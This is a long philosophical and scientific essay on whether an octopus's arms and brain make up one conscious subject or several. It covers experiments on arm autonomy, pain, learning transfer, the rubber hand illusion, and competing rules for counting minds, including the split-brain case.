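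In the human brain, visual area V4 is critical for forming visual representations, and the olfactory bulb is critical for smell. Each supports a different kind of experience, yet nobody concludes that one subject sees and another smells. To count as a separate subject, an octopus arm would have to be enough by itself for an experience, not merely contribute to one.

If the arms were conscious, it would still be unclear how many subjects they made up. The nerve ring connects all eight arms, so they might form one subject, with the brain as a second. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that Carls-Diamante could still defend nine subjects by saying that the ring unifies the arms' experiences without merging the subjects that have them. They admit that this is hard to imagine, and it is difficult to see who would have the arms' experiences together if no single subject had them all.

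In *Distributed Nervous System, Disunified Consciousness?* (2020), the philosopher van Woerkum rejects the assumption that consciousness has the same structure as the nervous system. Van Woerkum objects that people who compare a "unified" nervous system with "unified" consciousness take the word "unified" for granted, although its meaning is far from clear. Nerve cells can be connected more or less densely, but having two experiences together is not a matter of how many fibres connect nerve cells. Van Woerkum thinks we should first explain how an animal achieves a structured experience through *sensorimotor integration*, using its body, senses and nervous system together to deal with its surroundings.

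On this account, an octopus with a widely distributed nervous system could still have one unified consciousness. When it sees a crab, reaches for it, tastes it with its suckers and brings it to its mouth, its eyes, brain and arm are engaged with the same crab. But a severed arm also senses and responds to its surroundings, so the account does not obviously rule out experience in an arm. In a 2019 thesis with the same title, van Woerkum says we need an explanation at the level of the organism. Someone who thinks an arm is a subject could reply that this assumes what is in dispute.

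Gottlieb and Fischer are willing to grant Carls-Diamante's assumption that the structure of consciousness follows the structure of the nervous system, but they still reject her conclusion. They argue that we could learn something from the arms' autonomy about how an octopus's experiences are arranged only if we already knew that the arms had experiences.

### What theories of consciousness imply

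One way to approach the question is to ask what a theory of consciousness developed for humans implies about an arm. According to *global workspace theory*, a mental state is conscious if and only if it is in a workspace, which makes its content available to many systems at once, including those for reporting, planning, reasoning and making decisions. In people, the brain activity associated with this sharing sometimes appears as late as 300 milliseconds after a brief stimulus, as Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*.

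The psychologist Jennifer Mather suggested in 2008 that octopuses must have something like a global workspace, because they can learn from visual and tactile cues and coordinate the two. If she is right, global workspace theory implies that octopuses are conscious. But Gottlieb and Fischer point out that the theory would not imply that an arm is conscious unless the arm had its own workspace. An arm that sends information to a workspace in the brain contributes to the octopus's experience, but this does not make the arm conscious, just as I would not become conscious of anything if your brain's workspace somehow contained my mental states.

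An arm with a workspace should be able to use one piece of information in several ways, such as using a bitter taste both to reject a piece of food now and to search somewhere else later. A severed arm that rejects a sardine soaked in quinine uses the taste in only one way, and a reflex could do that. Gottlieb and Fischer do not rule out a workspace outside the brain. The network of all eight arm cords might combine information before passing it on, so that it and the brain worked like two connected internet routers. But this would give an octopus two subjects, not nine, and they know of no evidence for it.

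According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it. An octopus consciously sees a crab only if it also represents itself, in some way, as seeing one. In the best-known version, this awareness is a thought, which may seem to exclude most animals. Defenders reply that the thought can be very simple, and other versions don't require concepts.

An arm would therefore have to register its own sensing as well as what it sensed. The map Grasso proposes would not be enough, because it would represent where the arm is and what it is touching, but not that the arm is sensing anything. Gottlieb and Fischer find no evidence that an arm meets this condition, and no better support for conscious arms in integrated information theory.

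Key and Brown apply a related requirement to the whole octopus, arguing that an animal can feel pain only if some of its neural networks monitor others and predict what they will do next. They find suitable connections in the human cortex but not in the octopus brain, and conclude that octopuses feel no pain. If they are right, an arm is very unlikely to feel any. But they base their model of the necessary wiring on humans, and an octopus might do the same job with different wiring. Sinmez and colleagues caution against assuming that consciousness requires a brain organised like ours, and say that no theory provides an agreed test for consciousness across species.

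### Looking for signs in behaviour

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested a way to investigate this without choosing a theory of consciousness. He assumes only that certain abilities are easier to use when an animal perceives something consciously than when it perceives it unconsciously. Researchers can look for these abilities in animals. One is rapid *reversal learning*, in which an animal learns that one of two things brings food, and then quickly learns the opposite when the experimenter switches them. Octopuses seem able to do this, but Gottlieb and Fischer say there is no evidence that a single arm can.

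The older experiments on touch do not rule out the possibility that an octopus arm has experiences of its own. In those experiments, octopuses without an upper brain could not learn to reject the wrong texture with one arm. But they still had the lower brain, which holds back an arm's rejection reflex, so their arms might have learned something that the lower brain prevented them from showing. A disconnected arm would be a fairer test, but even if it failed to learn, that would not prove it felt nothing, since a creature could be conscious without learning quickly.

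The distinction between the arm and the animal also matters when people say that octopuses are sentient, meaning that they can have feelings. In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues assess octopuses against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and some about behaviour, and have high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six. This is good evidence that an octopus contains at least one subject, but not evidence about how many, because the criteria apply to the whole animal.

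### Pain in an arm

Pain is probably the best test of whether an arm has feelings, because an arm reacts so vividly to injury. Researchers distinguish pain from *nociception*, the detection of harmful things such as acid or extreme heat. Nociception can trigger a reflex whether or not the animal feels anything. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, says that nociception becomes an experience only through central monitoring and evaluation.

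The biologist Robyn Crook tested whether pygmy octopuses find pain unpleasant, using a method developed for mammals. Each octopus explored a tank that had a chamber with spotted walls at one end and a chamber with striped walls at the other, while a camera recorded which it preferred. The next day Crook injected one arm with either dilute acetic acid or harmless salt water, then shut the octopus in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Five or six hours later, the octopus could explore the whole tank again. The eight octopuses injected with acid now avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while the seven injected with salt water did not change their preference.

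In a second experiment, Crook injected acid or salt water and put each octopus in its preferred chamber, as before. She then injected a local anaesthetic, lidocaine, at the same place on the arm and put the octopus in the other chamber. Octopuses given acid came to prefer the chamber where they received lidocaine, while those given salt water did not. This suggests that lidocaine was rewarding only because it relieved pain.

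Sinmez and colleagues report that Schnell and colleagues have criticised this second experiment because Crook did not include a group that received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. Without that group, it is hard to tell whether the octopuses liked the second chamber because the pain had stopped there or because they disliked the first, where the acid had begun to hurt. The criticism does not affect the first experiment, which shows that octopuses learn to avoid a place where they had acid in one arm.

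That finding is evidence about the whole octopus rather than the arm. To avoid a chamber hours later, the animal had to connect the injury to its arm with the pattern on the walls, and visual information reaches the arms only through the brain. The octopuses also treated the wound with a different part of the body, as every one that had received acid groomed the spot with its beak throughout the 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin. Crook told the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) that they may have been trying to release the irritant, which might help after an anemone's sting. According to the published summary of her study, which IASP reproduces, local anaesthetic stopped the grooming.

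Crook then recorded signals in the nerves between the arms and the brain. After an injection of acid, the nerves kept firing for more than 30 minutes, and lidocaine quickly stopped the firing. This shows that signals about an injury can travel from the arm towards the brain and continue long after a reflex would be over. It does not show that anything felt the injury, because Crook had removed the brain before making the recordings.

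The natural reading of these experiments is that an octopus can feel pain *in* an arm without the arm feeling it, as Gottlieb and Fischer put it. Similarly, when you stub your toe, you feel pain in the toe but don't think the toe is suffering.

Before Crook's study, Key and Brown argued that avoidance learning is not good evidence of pain even in the whole octopus. They cite octopuses that had lost only the inferior frontal system, which normally lets an arm reject objects. When one of these animals got an electric shock for holding the wrong object, it swam away quickly, still gripping the object. Key and Brown conclude that pain could not be what teaches octopuses to let go, since these animals reacted strongly to the shock and still did not learn. But an animal might feel a shock and be unable to connect it with the object, or be unable to open its grip. Crook's octopuses were also choosing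 a place hours after the injection, which is harder to explain as a local circuit switching between holding and letting go.

In *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris*, Pieroni, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) also cite experiments in which severed octopus arms pulled back from acid. They call this a reflex, and attribute grooming and guarding an injured arm to the central brain. Their own study identified 51 octopus genes that are probably involved in nociception. They then tested nematode worms with mutations in matching genes, and used the worms' responses to acid to choose 19 genes for further study. These tiny worms evidently share much of the molecular equipment for detecting harm, so its presence in an octopus arm is weak evidence that the arm feels anything.

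Rowell's severed octopus arms flinched from a needle, but Gottlieb and Fischer agree with Key and Brown that the flinch does not show that the arms felt it. Gottlieb and Fischer argue that pain can be unconscious. Key and Brown think an unfelt pain is a contradiction in terms, and would say that the arms were not in pain at all.

Gottlieb and Fischer add that people with severed spinal cords may pull their legs away from a harmful stimulus without feeling it. This is good evidence that withdrawal doesn't require the person to feel anything, but weaker evidence that nothing feels the stimulus. The person's report depends on the brain, and a subject in the lower spinal cord, if there were one, could not speak. Pflüger could have made the same reply. The patient's report alone does not refute the idea of such a subject, though most people find it absurd. Similarly, a split-brain patient's report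 that he saw nothing on the left does not show that his right hemisphere saw nothing.

Crook's method suggests a better way to look for feeling in an arm. An experimenter could let a disconnected arm touch a rough surface while acid irritated it and a smooth surface while an anaesthetic took effect, then see which it preferred after the acid had gone. Carls-Diamante reports a proposal that an arm can store information for up to an hour, so this might be possible before the tissue died. Learning to avoid the rough surface would not prove that the arm was conscious, since simple circuits can also learn. But it would be similar to what Crook's octopuses did, and much more than pulling away from a needle.

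## Does the octopus as a whole have one self?

Crook's octopuses avoided a chamber they had seen because of an injury they had felt in one arm, so something in each animal combined what it saw with what it felt. Jennifer Mather thinks octopuses do this all the time, and that each has a single mind. In 2021 she considered three reasons to doubt that an octopus has only one mind. The left and right sides of its brain do partly different jobs, its arms control much of their own movement, and its senses may compete with one another. Its mind could therefore be divided between the left and right sides of its brain, or between its brain and its arms, and evidence against one division may not rule out the other.

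### Training one side

In *Lateral Interaction and Transfer in the Tactile Memory of the Octopus*, Wells and Young (1966) ran roughly the same experiment on octopuses that Sperry and Myers had run on cats. They cut the optic nerves of 35 octopuses so that the animals had to rely on touch, then offered them plastic balls two centimetres across, some smooth and some grooved. An untrained octopus passes either kind towards its mouth. Wells and Young gave the octopuses fish for taking a smooth ball and a small electric shock for taking a grooved one. They offered the balls only to the right arms, and took each ball away before it reached the mouth so that the left arms learned nothing directly.

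Fourteen octopuses with intact brains averaged 81% correct in their first 80 trials. After such training, an intact octopus also chooses correctly with its left arms. Wells and Young cut the upper brains of ten other octopuses down the middle before training. These animals scored 64% in their first 80 trials and 82% in the next 80, so they could still learn. But they scored 49% with their left arms, which is about what guessing would give.

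After the first 80 trials, Wells and Young performed the same operation on eight of the fourteen intact octopuses, whose left arms then scored 62% over 640 tests. The scores depended on where the cut fell. Three animals whose left half-brain kept some tissue from the right scored between 74% and 80%. Two with almost exactly central cuts scored 66% and 61%, and three with damage to the left half did no better than chance. Wells and Young concluded that an intact octopus stores what it learns by touch on both sides of its brain, even when only one side has been trained.

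Two copies of a memory don't show that there is one subject, since two people can remember the same lesson. The speed of learning is better evidence. Wells and Young think the intact octopuses learned faster because both halves of the brain normally help to decide what the arms on either side do. Illness from the operation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the operated octopuses took about as large a share of the balls as the intact ones (62% against 63%) and only confused the two kinds more often. Wells and Young admit that this doesn't prove the halves work together, but call it the simplest assumption. If they are right, the two halves of an intact octopus brain pool information for a single choice, which split-brain patients usually cannot do with KEY and RING.

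Wells and Young also tried to test the idea directly by training three intact octopuses on both sides at once. Each side seemed to discriminate better than the trained side of octopuses trained on only one. But these three had twice as many trials a day and took fewer balls of any kind. Taking fewer balls by itself reduces the most common mistake, which was taking a rough one. Wells and Young called the result inconclusive.

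### The eyes and the vertical lobe

Wells and Young summarise similar experiments on sight that W. R. A. Muntz had done in 1961. He trained octopuses to tell shapes apart with one eye and tested them with the other. Easy lessons transferred almost perfectly, and harder ones less well. If, before training, Muntz cut through the midline of the tract that joins the superior frontal lobe to the *vertical lobe*, at the top of the brain, the lessons did not transfer. If he made the cut after training, the octopus could still tell the shapes apart with the untrained eye, so the lesson had presumably reached both sides of the brain by then.

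The incomplete transfer of hard lessons is weak evidence for two subjects. A connection that carries coarse information better than fine detail would produce the same result in an animal with only one subject. Octopuses also transfer what they learn better than the pigeons that had to relearn a shape almost from the beginning when it moved to the other side.

Touch lessons can cross from one side of an octopus's brain to the other without the vertical lobe, so that lobe may not be what makes an octopus one subject. When Wells and Young divided only the inferior frontal system, the part of the brain that octopuses need for learning by touch, five animals still scored 73% with their untrained arms. The lesson had evidently crossed somewhere else, presumably through the vertical lobe and the lobes connected to it. When one of these animals later lost its vertical lobe as well, its score with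 the untrained arms fell only from 74% to 68%, probably because it had already stored the lesson on both sides. Later work suggested that touch lessons cross mainly through the inferior frontal system, with the vertical lobe as a possible second route.

The vertical lobe also seems to do more than link the two sides. In *Short-Term Learning and Interocular Transfer in Detour Experiments with Octopuses*, Wells (1967) ran 1,071 trials in which octopuses had to take an indirect route through a corridor. Those that finished within 20 or 30 seconds rarely went wrong, while those that took two minutes or more were wrong about half the time. Octopuses without a vertical lobe made more mistakes, especially on slow runs, but not because information failed to pass between their eyes. The lobe may help an octopus remember where it is going. Muntz, Sutherland and Young found that octopuses without one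 could still tell two shapes apart moderately well when they saw both at once. So an octopus without a vertical lobe can still perceive and choose, but its memory is poorer.

### Combining eyes and arms

Transfer between left and right does not settle whether the arms and the brain belong to one subject. Gutnick's maze experiments, in which octopuses learned to steer a single arm, are more useful on this question. Her team also tested whether the arm itself had done the learning. Lab News reports that once octopuses had mastered either kind of maze, they could get through it with arms they had not used before. Gutnick concluded that the brain does the learning and then makes it available to every arm.

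The lesson probably did not bypass the brain by passing from arm to arm through the nerve ring. In the touch experiments, Wells and Young cut the upper brain but left the ring intact, and what the right arms had learned did not transfer to the left arms.

Octopuses also use sight and touch together to identify objects. Kawashima and Ikeda (2021), in *Evaluation of Visual and Tactile Perception by Plain-Body Octopus*, gave octopuses four models that looked and felt like a crab to different degrees. How quickly the animals touched a model and how long they held it suggested that they combined the two kinds of information. In *Cross-modal object recognition and reliability between visual and tactile senses*, Kawashima and Ikeda (2025) report that octopuses can use one of these senses to recognise an object they know through the other, and that they rely more on touch when an object is new. Octopuses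 evidently connect how an object looks with how it feels.

*Cephalopod Behavior* describes two regions of the octopus brain, the dorsal basal and subvertical lobes, that receive signals from all over the body and may do a job like that of the mammalian cortex. Information from the arms could therefore come together there, but the anatomy doesn't show how much of it does.

Mather (2019), in *What and where is an octopus's mind?*, concludes that control of an octopus's body is distributed but its mind is not. Some octopuses carry the two halves of a coconut shell across open sand and later shelter inside them. She argues that the arms work out how to grip the shells but take no part in the decision to bring them. She defines a mind as whatever controls an animal's behaviour by seeking information, organising it and using it flexibly, and finds no evidence that the nerve cells in the arms do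 this. She also points out that the psychologist Bennett Schwartz called the octopus a "community of independent minds" partly because he mistakenly believed that experimenters had trained its arms independently of each other.

Her definition makes it easier to conclude that an octopus has a single mind, since the animal has one body to control and usually does one thing at a time. The definition still allows for a system that feels something without deciding anything, but anyone who thinks the arms contain such a system needs evidence beyond the arms' skill at moving.

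### A second brain made of arms

In a 2014 chapter, "The octopus with two brains", the biologist Frank Grasso counted the central brain as one brain and the network of all eight arm cords as the other. He suggested that the arm network makes its own representation of what the body touches, since the central brain's higher movement centres seem to have no map of the body.

If two brains meant two subjects, one would be in the head and the other would extend through all the arms. Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Octopus experience*, notes that Carls-Diamante raised this possibility in 2017 without endorsing it, drawing on Grasso. The reason for counting two subjects instead of nine is that the nerve ring joins the arms. If a separate subject needs a separate system of information, it is hard to draw a boundary around a single arm. A boundary between the arms and the brain looks more plausible, because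 relatively few fibres cross it.

Godfrey-Smith nevertheless doubts the two-subject view, because he thinks the arm network may be large enough to support a subject but is not integrated enough. The evidence about the ring supports him. The ring helps the arms coordinate, but nobody has shown that it lets one arm use what another has learned, and the split octopuses suggest that it doesn't. A defender of the view could reply that a subject might feel things throughout the arms without remembering them for long. This is possible, but it abandons most of the reasons for comparing the arm network to a brain.

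It is also unclear how separate the two brains Grasso describes are. In his chapter's subtitle, he asks how the central and distributed representations are integrated, which assumes that they are. Human vision and touch also depend on different parts of the cortex, yet most people see and feel a cup as one thing.

### An octopus that pulls itself together

Godfrey-Smith proposes that the extent of an octopus's experience changes with its attention. When an octopus jets away, changes colour all over or builds a den, it acts as one animal. He has seen an octopus advance on another from some distance with a single arm raised like a fist, which suggests that the brain was controlling that arm. At other times an octopus's attention lapses and its arms explore by themselves. He conjectures that attention "pulls together" the animal, and that a single subject exists throughout, taking in more of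 the body at some times than at others. He thinks the arms are probably too simple to be subjects even when they act on their own.

He calls part of this "purely a conjecture". In his 2020 book *Metazoa* he again considered the possibility that an octopus might shift between a unified state and one in which the arms control themselves. The idea resembles Bayne's switch model for split-brain patients, except that the single consciousness would grow and shrink instead of moving from place to place.

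There is some evidence that the two states can occur together. In Gutnick's first maze, the arm had to leave the water on its way to the food, so the octopus could not follow a taste and had to steer by sight. Godfrey-Smith wrote in *The Mind of an Octopus* that the arm that found the food also crawled and felt its way. The brain seemed to set the arm's overall path while the arm searched locally. If central and local control usually work at the same time, an octopus may never need to switch between them.

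People's experience also changes with attention. Someone absorbed in writing may not notice the pressure of the chair, but few would say that the person then extends less far into the body. In his notes for the talk *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience* (2017), Godfrey-Smith suggested that the pressure may still affect what it feels like to be that person, for instance if a less comfortable seat slows the writing slightly or changes the person's mood. Similarly, a wandering octopus arm might affect the animal's experience even when the animal is not attending to it. The subject's boundary would then stay the same, and only the vividness of different parts would change.

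To test whether an octopus is always unified or switches in and out of unity, an experimenter could, for example, let one arm learn to find food behind a rough surface while the octopus watched a crab through glass. The experimenter would then test that arm and another one, and repeat the procedure with undistracted octopuses. If an octopus is always unified, both arms should do about equally well, even if distraction makes both worse. If the arms run themselves when attention is elsewhere, only the first arm should show the learning for a while, but the learning should transfer to the second arm when the octopus is paying attention to the first.

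Poor performance by both arms would tell us little, because people also learn badly when they are distracted. The test also assumes that an arm can store information locally, which biologists have proposed but not clearly demonstrated. A positive result would show only that access to information comes and goes. That would fit Godfrey-Smith's idea of a single subject that changes size, but it would also fit an octopus in which each arm became a subject for a few minutes.

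### Treating an arm as its own

An octopus might also have a self in the narrower sense of treating one body as its own. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* lists a sense of owning one's body and a sense of causing one's own movements among the minimal forms of self. Psychologists study body ownership in people with the *rubber hand illusion*. A researcher strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand belongs to them. Monkeys and mice respond similarly.

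In 2025 the two biologists who had made the model crabs tried this with octopuses. Smithsonian magazine's *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion, Just Like Humans* describes how they hid one of an octopus's arms behind a partition and put a soft gel arm where the animal could see it. They stroked both arms for about eight seconds, then pinched only the fake one with tweezers. Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, report that the octopus pulled back its real arm in 79% of trials, changed its posture in 56%, changed colour in 47% and fled in 25%.

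The biologists also pinched the fake arm after stroking the two arms out of time with each other, after not stroking them at all, and when the real arm was curved and the fake one straight. The octopuses pulled back an arm in no more than 10% of trials in any of these conditions, so it is unlikely that they were simply alarmed by tweezers near an arm. If they had instead learned in eight seconds that seeing a touch on the fake arm goes with feeling one on the real arm, and so expected a pinch, they should have expected it when the postures differed too, since the strokes still matched.

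In the posture test, the octopus could not see its hidden arm, so it probably had some information from the arm itself about the arm's position. Earlier experiments had suggested that little such information reaches the brain. Perhaps enough gets through for an octopus to detect a mismatch, but not enough for it to learn to tell objects apart by weight.

Scientific American's *Freaky 'Rubber Hand' Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* says that all six octopuses that met the researchers' test conditions reacted, but the group was small and others might have behaved differently. Octopuses also cannot say what they feel. Cadete and Longo consider whether the animals have a sophisticated defence system and no experience of owning an arm. They think that is less likely because the response required combining sight, touch and posture, and involved several kinds of behaviour at once. The philosopher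 Kristin Andrews told Scientific American that the study seems to be evidence of body awareness, but cautioned against assuming that octopuses distinguish a core self from the body, as people seem to.

The most important fact for counting subjects is that the octopus withdrew an arm because of something it saw. The response must have gone through the brain, which therefore treats that arm as part of a body to protect. This counts against the idea that the brain has little to do with the arms, but it does not show that the octopus contains only one subject. If a split-brain patient contains two subjects, as Schechter thinks, each presumably treats the whole body as its own, since patients say "I" about what either hand does. Likewise, an arm network with feelings could coexist with a brain that treats the arms as its own. Cadete and Longo suggest repeating the experiment using only touch and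 taste, to see whether an arm can contribute to a sense of the body by itself.

Octopuses can also use mirrors. Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, trained three octopuses to reach a reward that they could see only in a reflection, and the animals got faster with practice. This shows that an octopus can work out where a reflected object is. It is not evidence that an octopus recognises itself, because it can find the reward without knowing that the octopus in the mirror is itself.

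### Four ways to count

The models below make different predictions, mostly about which information is available to which part of the animal.

| Model | What it predicts | What favours it | What strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | What one arm or eye takes in can guide the rest of the body, even if the arms work out the details of their movements | Octopuses do mazes with arms that have not practised; lessons cross between sides; seeing a fake arm pinched makes an octopus withdraw a real one | Hard visual lessons transfer poorly between the eyes; the brain seems to get little information about weight or how the arms are bent |
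| Two subjects, one in the brain and one in the arm network | The arms share information with one another that the brain lacks | The nerve ring joins the arms; they have most of the neurons; octopuses often bring in a neighbouring arm | Touch lessons stop crossing after a cut in the upper brain, although the ring is intact |
| Nine subjects | Each arm has information, and perhaps preferences, that the other arms and the brain lack | Severed arms grip, reach and recoil | The nerve ring links the arms; maze lessons reach every arm; learning by touch depends on the upper brain |
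| Switching | The brain and the other arms can use an arm's information when the octopus is attending, and less of it at other times | Octopuses sometimes act as a whole, while at other times their arms seem to wander | Central and local control worked together in the maze; nobody has compared transfer with and without attention |

In his summary of work on counting subjects, the philosopher Joe Gottlieb puts the probability of nine subjects in an octopus at no more than 0.025, and the probability of more than one subject in a split-brain patient at no more than 0.1. These numbers are his judgement. They are low because he thinks we should not posit extra subjects without evidence that parts of an animal are conscious.

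The entries that count against the one-subject model are less damaging than those that count against the other models. Information that never leaves an arm is evidence against a single subject only if something in the arm experiences it. The two-subject and nine-subject models require the arms to have something of their own beyond skilled movement, but in the experiments that tested for learning, octopuses needed their brains to learn.

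## By what rule should minds be counted?

Two people could accept every experiment on octopuses and still disagree about how many minds an octopus has, because they count by different rules. Wells and Young found that the two halves of an octopus's brain probably pool what they know when the animal chooses a ball. For someone who counts minds by shared information, their finding is evidence that the octopus has one. Someone who counts one mind per body would say it has one whatever the experiment had shown.

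### Five rules and what they take for granted

The simplest rule is to count living animals. Bayne does this when he claims that a subject's experiences are always unified, because by "subject" he means an animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards this unity as a biological necessity, part of how a human being is meant to work. On that view, a patient whose consciousness was divided by surgery would not refute his claim, just as a three-legged dog does not refute the claim that dogs have four legs.

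Counting minds by counting animals assumes that each body has at most one mind. Vogel's *Counting Minds and Mental States* (2014) discusses the pushmi-pullyu, an animal from the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. If a lion roars, both heads presumably hear it, and if their brains are completely unconnected, there are presumably two experiences of the roar. The reason for calling the pushmi-pullyu two animals would be that it has two brains, and that is no longer counting by bodies.

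Schwitzgebel and Nelson instead count groups of experiences. A group of fully unified experiences counts as one subject if it is not part of a larger such group. This rule assumes that experiences fall into groups with clear edges, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson themselves doubt.

Counting minds by access unity is easier to test, but the answer may depend on what the information is used for. Marcel (1994) discusses three split-brain patients who could make "higher or lower" comparisons across the midline better than chance, but could not say whether the two items were the same. By this rule, the patients would have one mind for the first task and two for the second. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that their consciousness might be partially unified, while Marcel thought the results might have little to do with consciousness.

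Schechter's rule concerns how mental states affect one another. In her summary of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she imagines believing that her hairbrush is under the bed. The belief makes her look there, and so she sees the hairbrush. This effect is *indirect* because it works through an action and a new perception. When seeing the hairbrush makes her believe that it is there, the effect is *direct*.

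She argues that a mental state is a belief or a perception because of its direct effects. Beliefs often lead to new perceptions, as in the hairbrush case. Yet people naturally say that perceptions cause beliefs and not the other way round, because they have only direct effects in mind. If thinking consists of states that regularly affect one another directly in these ways, then one thinker is one system in which they do. In a split-brain patient, what the right hemisphere sees seldom directly produces a belief in the left, though the left may learn of it by seeing what the left hand does. *The Subject in Neuropsychology* (2015) attributes the impression that these patients have two minds to the rarity of such direct effects, since two people's minds also interact only through behaviour and the senses.

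The philosopher Luke Roelofs asked Schechter whether this distinction would break up ordinary minds. If being afraid involves feeling one's own heart race, then a frightened person's mental states affect one another through the body. Schechter replied that indirect effects are common within a single mind and do not by themselves show that there are two. For there to be two minds, each system must also be able to think without the other, which includes wanting things and making decisions as well as seeing. A frightened person's visual system can't do this, so it is not a second mind.

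This requirement counts against an octopus arm having a mind of its own. Even if a severed arm passes Carls-Diamante's test for independence, Schechter's rule also requires it to have its own desires and make its own decisions, and nobody has shown that it does. Schechter thinks that two minds can interact directly to some extent, and that this may happen in the Hogan twins, whose brains are joined. Under her rule, the number of minds depends on how systematic the interaction is, which is a matter of degree.

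The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory replaces this judgement with a calculation. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). Roughly, one works out how much a system's present state constrains its past and future states, then imagines cutting the system in two where the cut would make the least difference. Φ measures how much of that constraint the cut would destroy. If the two parts already work separately, the cut destroys none of it, so Φ is zero.

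A brain contains many overlapping systems with some integrated information (Φ), such as one hemisphere, the whole brain, and the whole brain minus a single neuron. Under the theory's *exclusion* rule, only the system with the highest Φ among those that overlap is conscious. Suppose each hemisphere has a Φ of 10 and the whole brain has 10.1. The whole brain is then the only subject, but if a surgeon cuts a few fibres and its Φ falls to 9.9, each hemisphere becomes a separate subject.

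Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, but object that it does so by drawing implausibly sharp lines. The theory is also of little practical help, because a real brain can be divided in far too many ways for anyone to calculate Φ exactly.

Applied to the animals and patients discussed so far, the rules give different answers:

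| What to count | Split-brain patient | Pigeon raised in the light | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living bodies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of experiences felt together | 1 or 2, depending on whether experience divides along with the ability to compare | Unknown | Unknown |
| Groups of contents available together | 2 for most comparisons of shape, 1 for locating things | 1 for choosing between colours, perhaps more for shapes seen to one side | 1 for maze lessons, unclear for weight |
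| Systems whose states interact directly | 2 in some patients, according to Schechter | Probably 1, because the hemispheres' lessons combine inside the brain | Probably 1, because no arm is known to want or decide anything |
| Systems with the highest Φ | Probably 2 | Nobody has calculated it | Nobody has calculated it |

### Three experiences and two links

Counting minds by unity is straightforward if every experience in a group is unified with all the others. Vogel describes a case in which this may not be so. A split-brain patient feels something with his left hand, hears a siren, and sees something on his right. He experiences the touch together with the siren, and the siren together with the sight, but not the touch together with the sight.

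If experiences belong to the same subject whenever a chain of unified experiences connects them, there is one subject, because A and C are both unified with B. If a subject is a group in which *every* experience is unified with every other, and to which no other experience can be added, there are two. One contains A and B, and the other contains B and C. No subject contains all three, because A and C are not unified. The two subjects overlap, since both include the sound of the siren.

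Suppose instead that subjects must be entirely separate, so that two experiences are unified exactly when they belong to the same subject. Then no count is correct. There are only five ways to sort three experiences into separate groups:

- A, B and C together, which wrongly unifies A with C.
- A and B together, with C alone, which breaks the link between B and C.
- B and C together, with A alone, which breaks the link between A and B.
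- A and C together, with B alone, which breaks both links and wrongly unifies A with C.
- All three apart, which breaks both links.

One solution is that the patient has two experiences of the siren, one joined to what his left hand feels and the other to what he sees on his right. There are then two separate subjects, and every link holds. Bayne objects that experiences are told apart by whose they are, what they are of and when they happen, so one patient can't have two experiences of the same siren at the same moment. But this assumes that the patient is one subject, which is what the two sides disagree about.

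Counting by chains has a different problem. A chain could pass through so many experiences that the ones at its two ends were almost unrelated. Vogel shows that limiting its length would not help much. Suppose that a subject's chain may have at most three links, and a person has four experiences linked in a row. A fifth experience in the row would force the chain to break, and nothing would determine where.

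Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a case against each rule. In the first, two aliens' brains share a little tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plainly two subjects, but counting by chains gives one. In the second case, a million experiences are shared, and only a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right edge are not unified with each other. This looks like one slightly divided subject, but counting the largest fully unified groups gives two. If the aliens' brains slowly fused, turning the first case into the second, neither "one" nor "two" would seem right at some stage in between.

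Two overlapping groups are still exactly two. The whole numbers from 1 to 999,999 and those from 2 to 1,000,000 are different sets, although they share almost all their members. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that one could count overlapping fields of experience in this way, but they think it would be a mistake to call each field a subject, because a creature with a single pair of unconnected dots would behave, and seem to itself, almost exactly like one subject.

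### Can consciousness be partly unified?

A real patient may be in the same condition as the patient with the siren. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, Salisbury (2023) discusses D.H., whose surgeons cut his corpus callosum when he was 15 but left the anterior commissure. When researchers tested D.H. and four other patients, four of the five could fully transfer visual information between their hemispheres. Touch did not transfer, and the researchers described D.H. as split for touch but not for sight.

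Suppose D.H. holds a pencil in his right hand and rests his left hand on his lap while he looks at a poster. His experience of the poster might be unified with the feeling in each hand, although the two feelings are not unified with each other. Salisbury admits that this example simplifies D.H.'s condition, as the commissure may pass on only some of what he sees. The tests also showed that information crossed between the hemispheres, but this does not quite show that an experience did.

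The philosopher Michael Lockwood gave a more general argument for partial unity in 1989. He imagined a surgeon cutting a patient's corpus callosum one fibre at a time, over hours or even years, while the patient stayed awake. It is hard to believe that cutting any single fibre would turn one mind into two. If some pairs of experiences can be unified while others are not, the change can be as gradual as the surgery. BT's nearly normal test results suggest that losing most of the fibres can make little difference, but nobody has tested the same person at many stages of the loss.

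Emotions may also connect experiences that are otherwise separate. If an experimenter shows a funny picture to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient may laugh without being able to say why. This could be a single feeling of amusement, unified with what each hemisphere sees, but Schechter points out that the left hemisphere might simply notice the laugh and conclude that there must have been a funny picture, as anybody else in the room could. She thinks that hormones and other bodily changes probably connect the hemispheres more closely than this, but that the best-known examples can be explained without such a connection.

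The usual objection to partial unity is that nobody can imagine it. Even Lockwood later admitted that he could not put himself in the position of such a subject. In the version of the objection Bayne considers, if partially unified subjects were possible, there would be something it is like to be one, and we should be able to imagine being one; we can't, so they are impossible. Bayne rejects it because people can probably imagine only a small part of the possible experiences. He still thinks partial unity is suspect. He does not see that it is impossible, but he can't see that it is possible either.

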